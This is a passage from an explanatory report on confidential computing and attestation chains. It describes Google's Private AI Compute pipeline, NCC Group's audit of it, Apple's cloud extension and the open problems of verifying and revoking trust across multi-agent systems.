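Google's Private AI Compute service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and each request crosses several attested machines. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service supports Magic Cue suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries in the Recorder app. Its machines form a fixed pipeline around a model and are not independent agents, but they raise the same problem as a chain of agents, because the phone talks to the first machine and depends on all of them.

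Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed the system for the security firm NCC Group. They describe the path of a request:

1. The phone connects through a relay that Cloudflare or Fastly operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Google.
2. It opens an encrypted session with a frontend server.
3. The frontend passes the request to an orchestration server, which picks a machine with Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.
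4. The TPU machine runs the model and returns the answer.
5. Another server filters the answer, for example for copyrighted text, before it goes back to the phone.

In Google's Private AI Compute, the frontend, orchestration and filter servers run in confidential VMs. The TPU machines use Google's own protections, which the company's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) calls comparable to a typical TEE. The brief says trust in the whole system comes from "transitive trust between these servers".

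That trust depends on Borg Prime, the program that schedules work across Google's network, which checks each server's evidence. Every server generates a key pair when it starts, and if its evidence passes, Borg Prime signs a time-limited token over the public key. The servers then use those tokens to authenticate one another over ALTS, Google's internal counterpart to TLS. The phone's software has the frontend's long-lived public key built in, while a separate service, Keystore, holds the private key. Keystore uses that key for a frontend only if the frontend presents a token from Borg Prime. According to the auditors, the phone therefore relies on Keystore and Borg Prime to work correctly.

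Google's service meets the conditions for relying on a chain fairly well within one company. Google alone decides which software is acceptable. It compares each server with internal reference values and publishes hashes of its server programs in a public ledger. The tokens expire, which limits stale approvals as long as the servers' clocks are right, so the system includes a protected time service. A key that each server keeps from startup ties the evidence to the connection. An intruder who stole this key could presumably impersonate the server until its token expired.

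NCC Group's *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review* describes eleven findings from 100 person-days of work by ten consultants, none rated above medium. One is that the session protocol doesn't record and verify a complete transcript of its messages. This "may result in various protocol attacks", though the auditors rated the overall risk as low and could not determine whether anyone could exploit it. In notes separate from the findings, they observed that a function meant to verify the binding between evidence and session reports success if there is no successful attestation result to bind. They said this shouldn't happen in normal operation and recommended that the function fail instead. Cocos AI's flaw with empty report data was the same kind of error.

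The audit did not cover AMD's confidential computing platform or the implementation of ALTS. The auditors could not confirm Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data. At the time, only Google and the auditors it had given access could check the running programs, but Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, and that user data could reach outsiders only if Google as an organization allowed it. Google could, for example, make Borg Prime issue false tokens to a modified frontend that copies the data. They consider some power of this kind unavoidable because Google also builds the chips that process the data. The hospital's chain crosses several firms, and no single organization has this control over it.

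Apple's extension of Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised must have attestation that starts from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen attestation key should not be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service, which serves the same purpose as Sakurai's endorsements. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, wherever the machines are, so Apple alone still decides which software to trust. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

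### Why no method covers the whole chain

Compound attestation combines the evidence of several machines into one claim about a chain. Forough and colleagues call it one of the more basic open problems in the field. They explain that attestation was designed for one verifier and one machine, and that no current TEE architecture supports passing trust from one check to the next. A complete method would have to cover which code ran, where each result came from, how fresh the evidence is, which approvals have been revoked, how far each delegation reaches, and how to check all this efficiently. They found no proposal that covers all six.

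Session-bound evidence covers the code and its freshness on one hop, co-signed records cover the origin of results, and tokens cover the reach of a delegation. These mechanisms are hard to combine because some of the requirements conflict. T can check whether an approval still stands by querying its issuer, but this delays each hop and reveals to the issuer who is working with whom. Using a stored answer is faster, but the answer may be out of date. The survey's list also omits privacy, which matters whenever the machines belong to competitors.

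Running several agents in one confidential VM removes the chain, so a verifier has only one machine to check. Omega does this, as does the Trusted Agent Platform described in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). The approach works for agents that can share a machine and an administrator. The same paper adds that governance requires evidence of what an agent is able to do, as well as evidence that it runs on verified hardware.

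Later work covers parts of the list. Liu and Yu's August 2026 records cover where results came from and who authorized each delegation, but they depend on an honest runtime and don't determine whether an action was permitted. InterSAGE, from the same month, combines identity, permission narrowing and signed traces, but has no proofs or measurements to test the design. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, from September, sets rules for incomplete evidence. A recipient marks missing, replayed or contradictory events as gaps, and other parties can file records that dispute them.

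Revocation has seen the least progress. Liu and Yu's prototype can revoke a key, but only in one verifier's list, and Agent2Agent does not define how to withdraw permissions. If the hospital learned that an intruder had taken over B, it would have to tell A and T separately. Until both had updated their lists, A could keep sending records to B, and the evidence the clerk received from O would not change.
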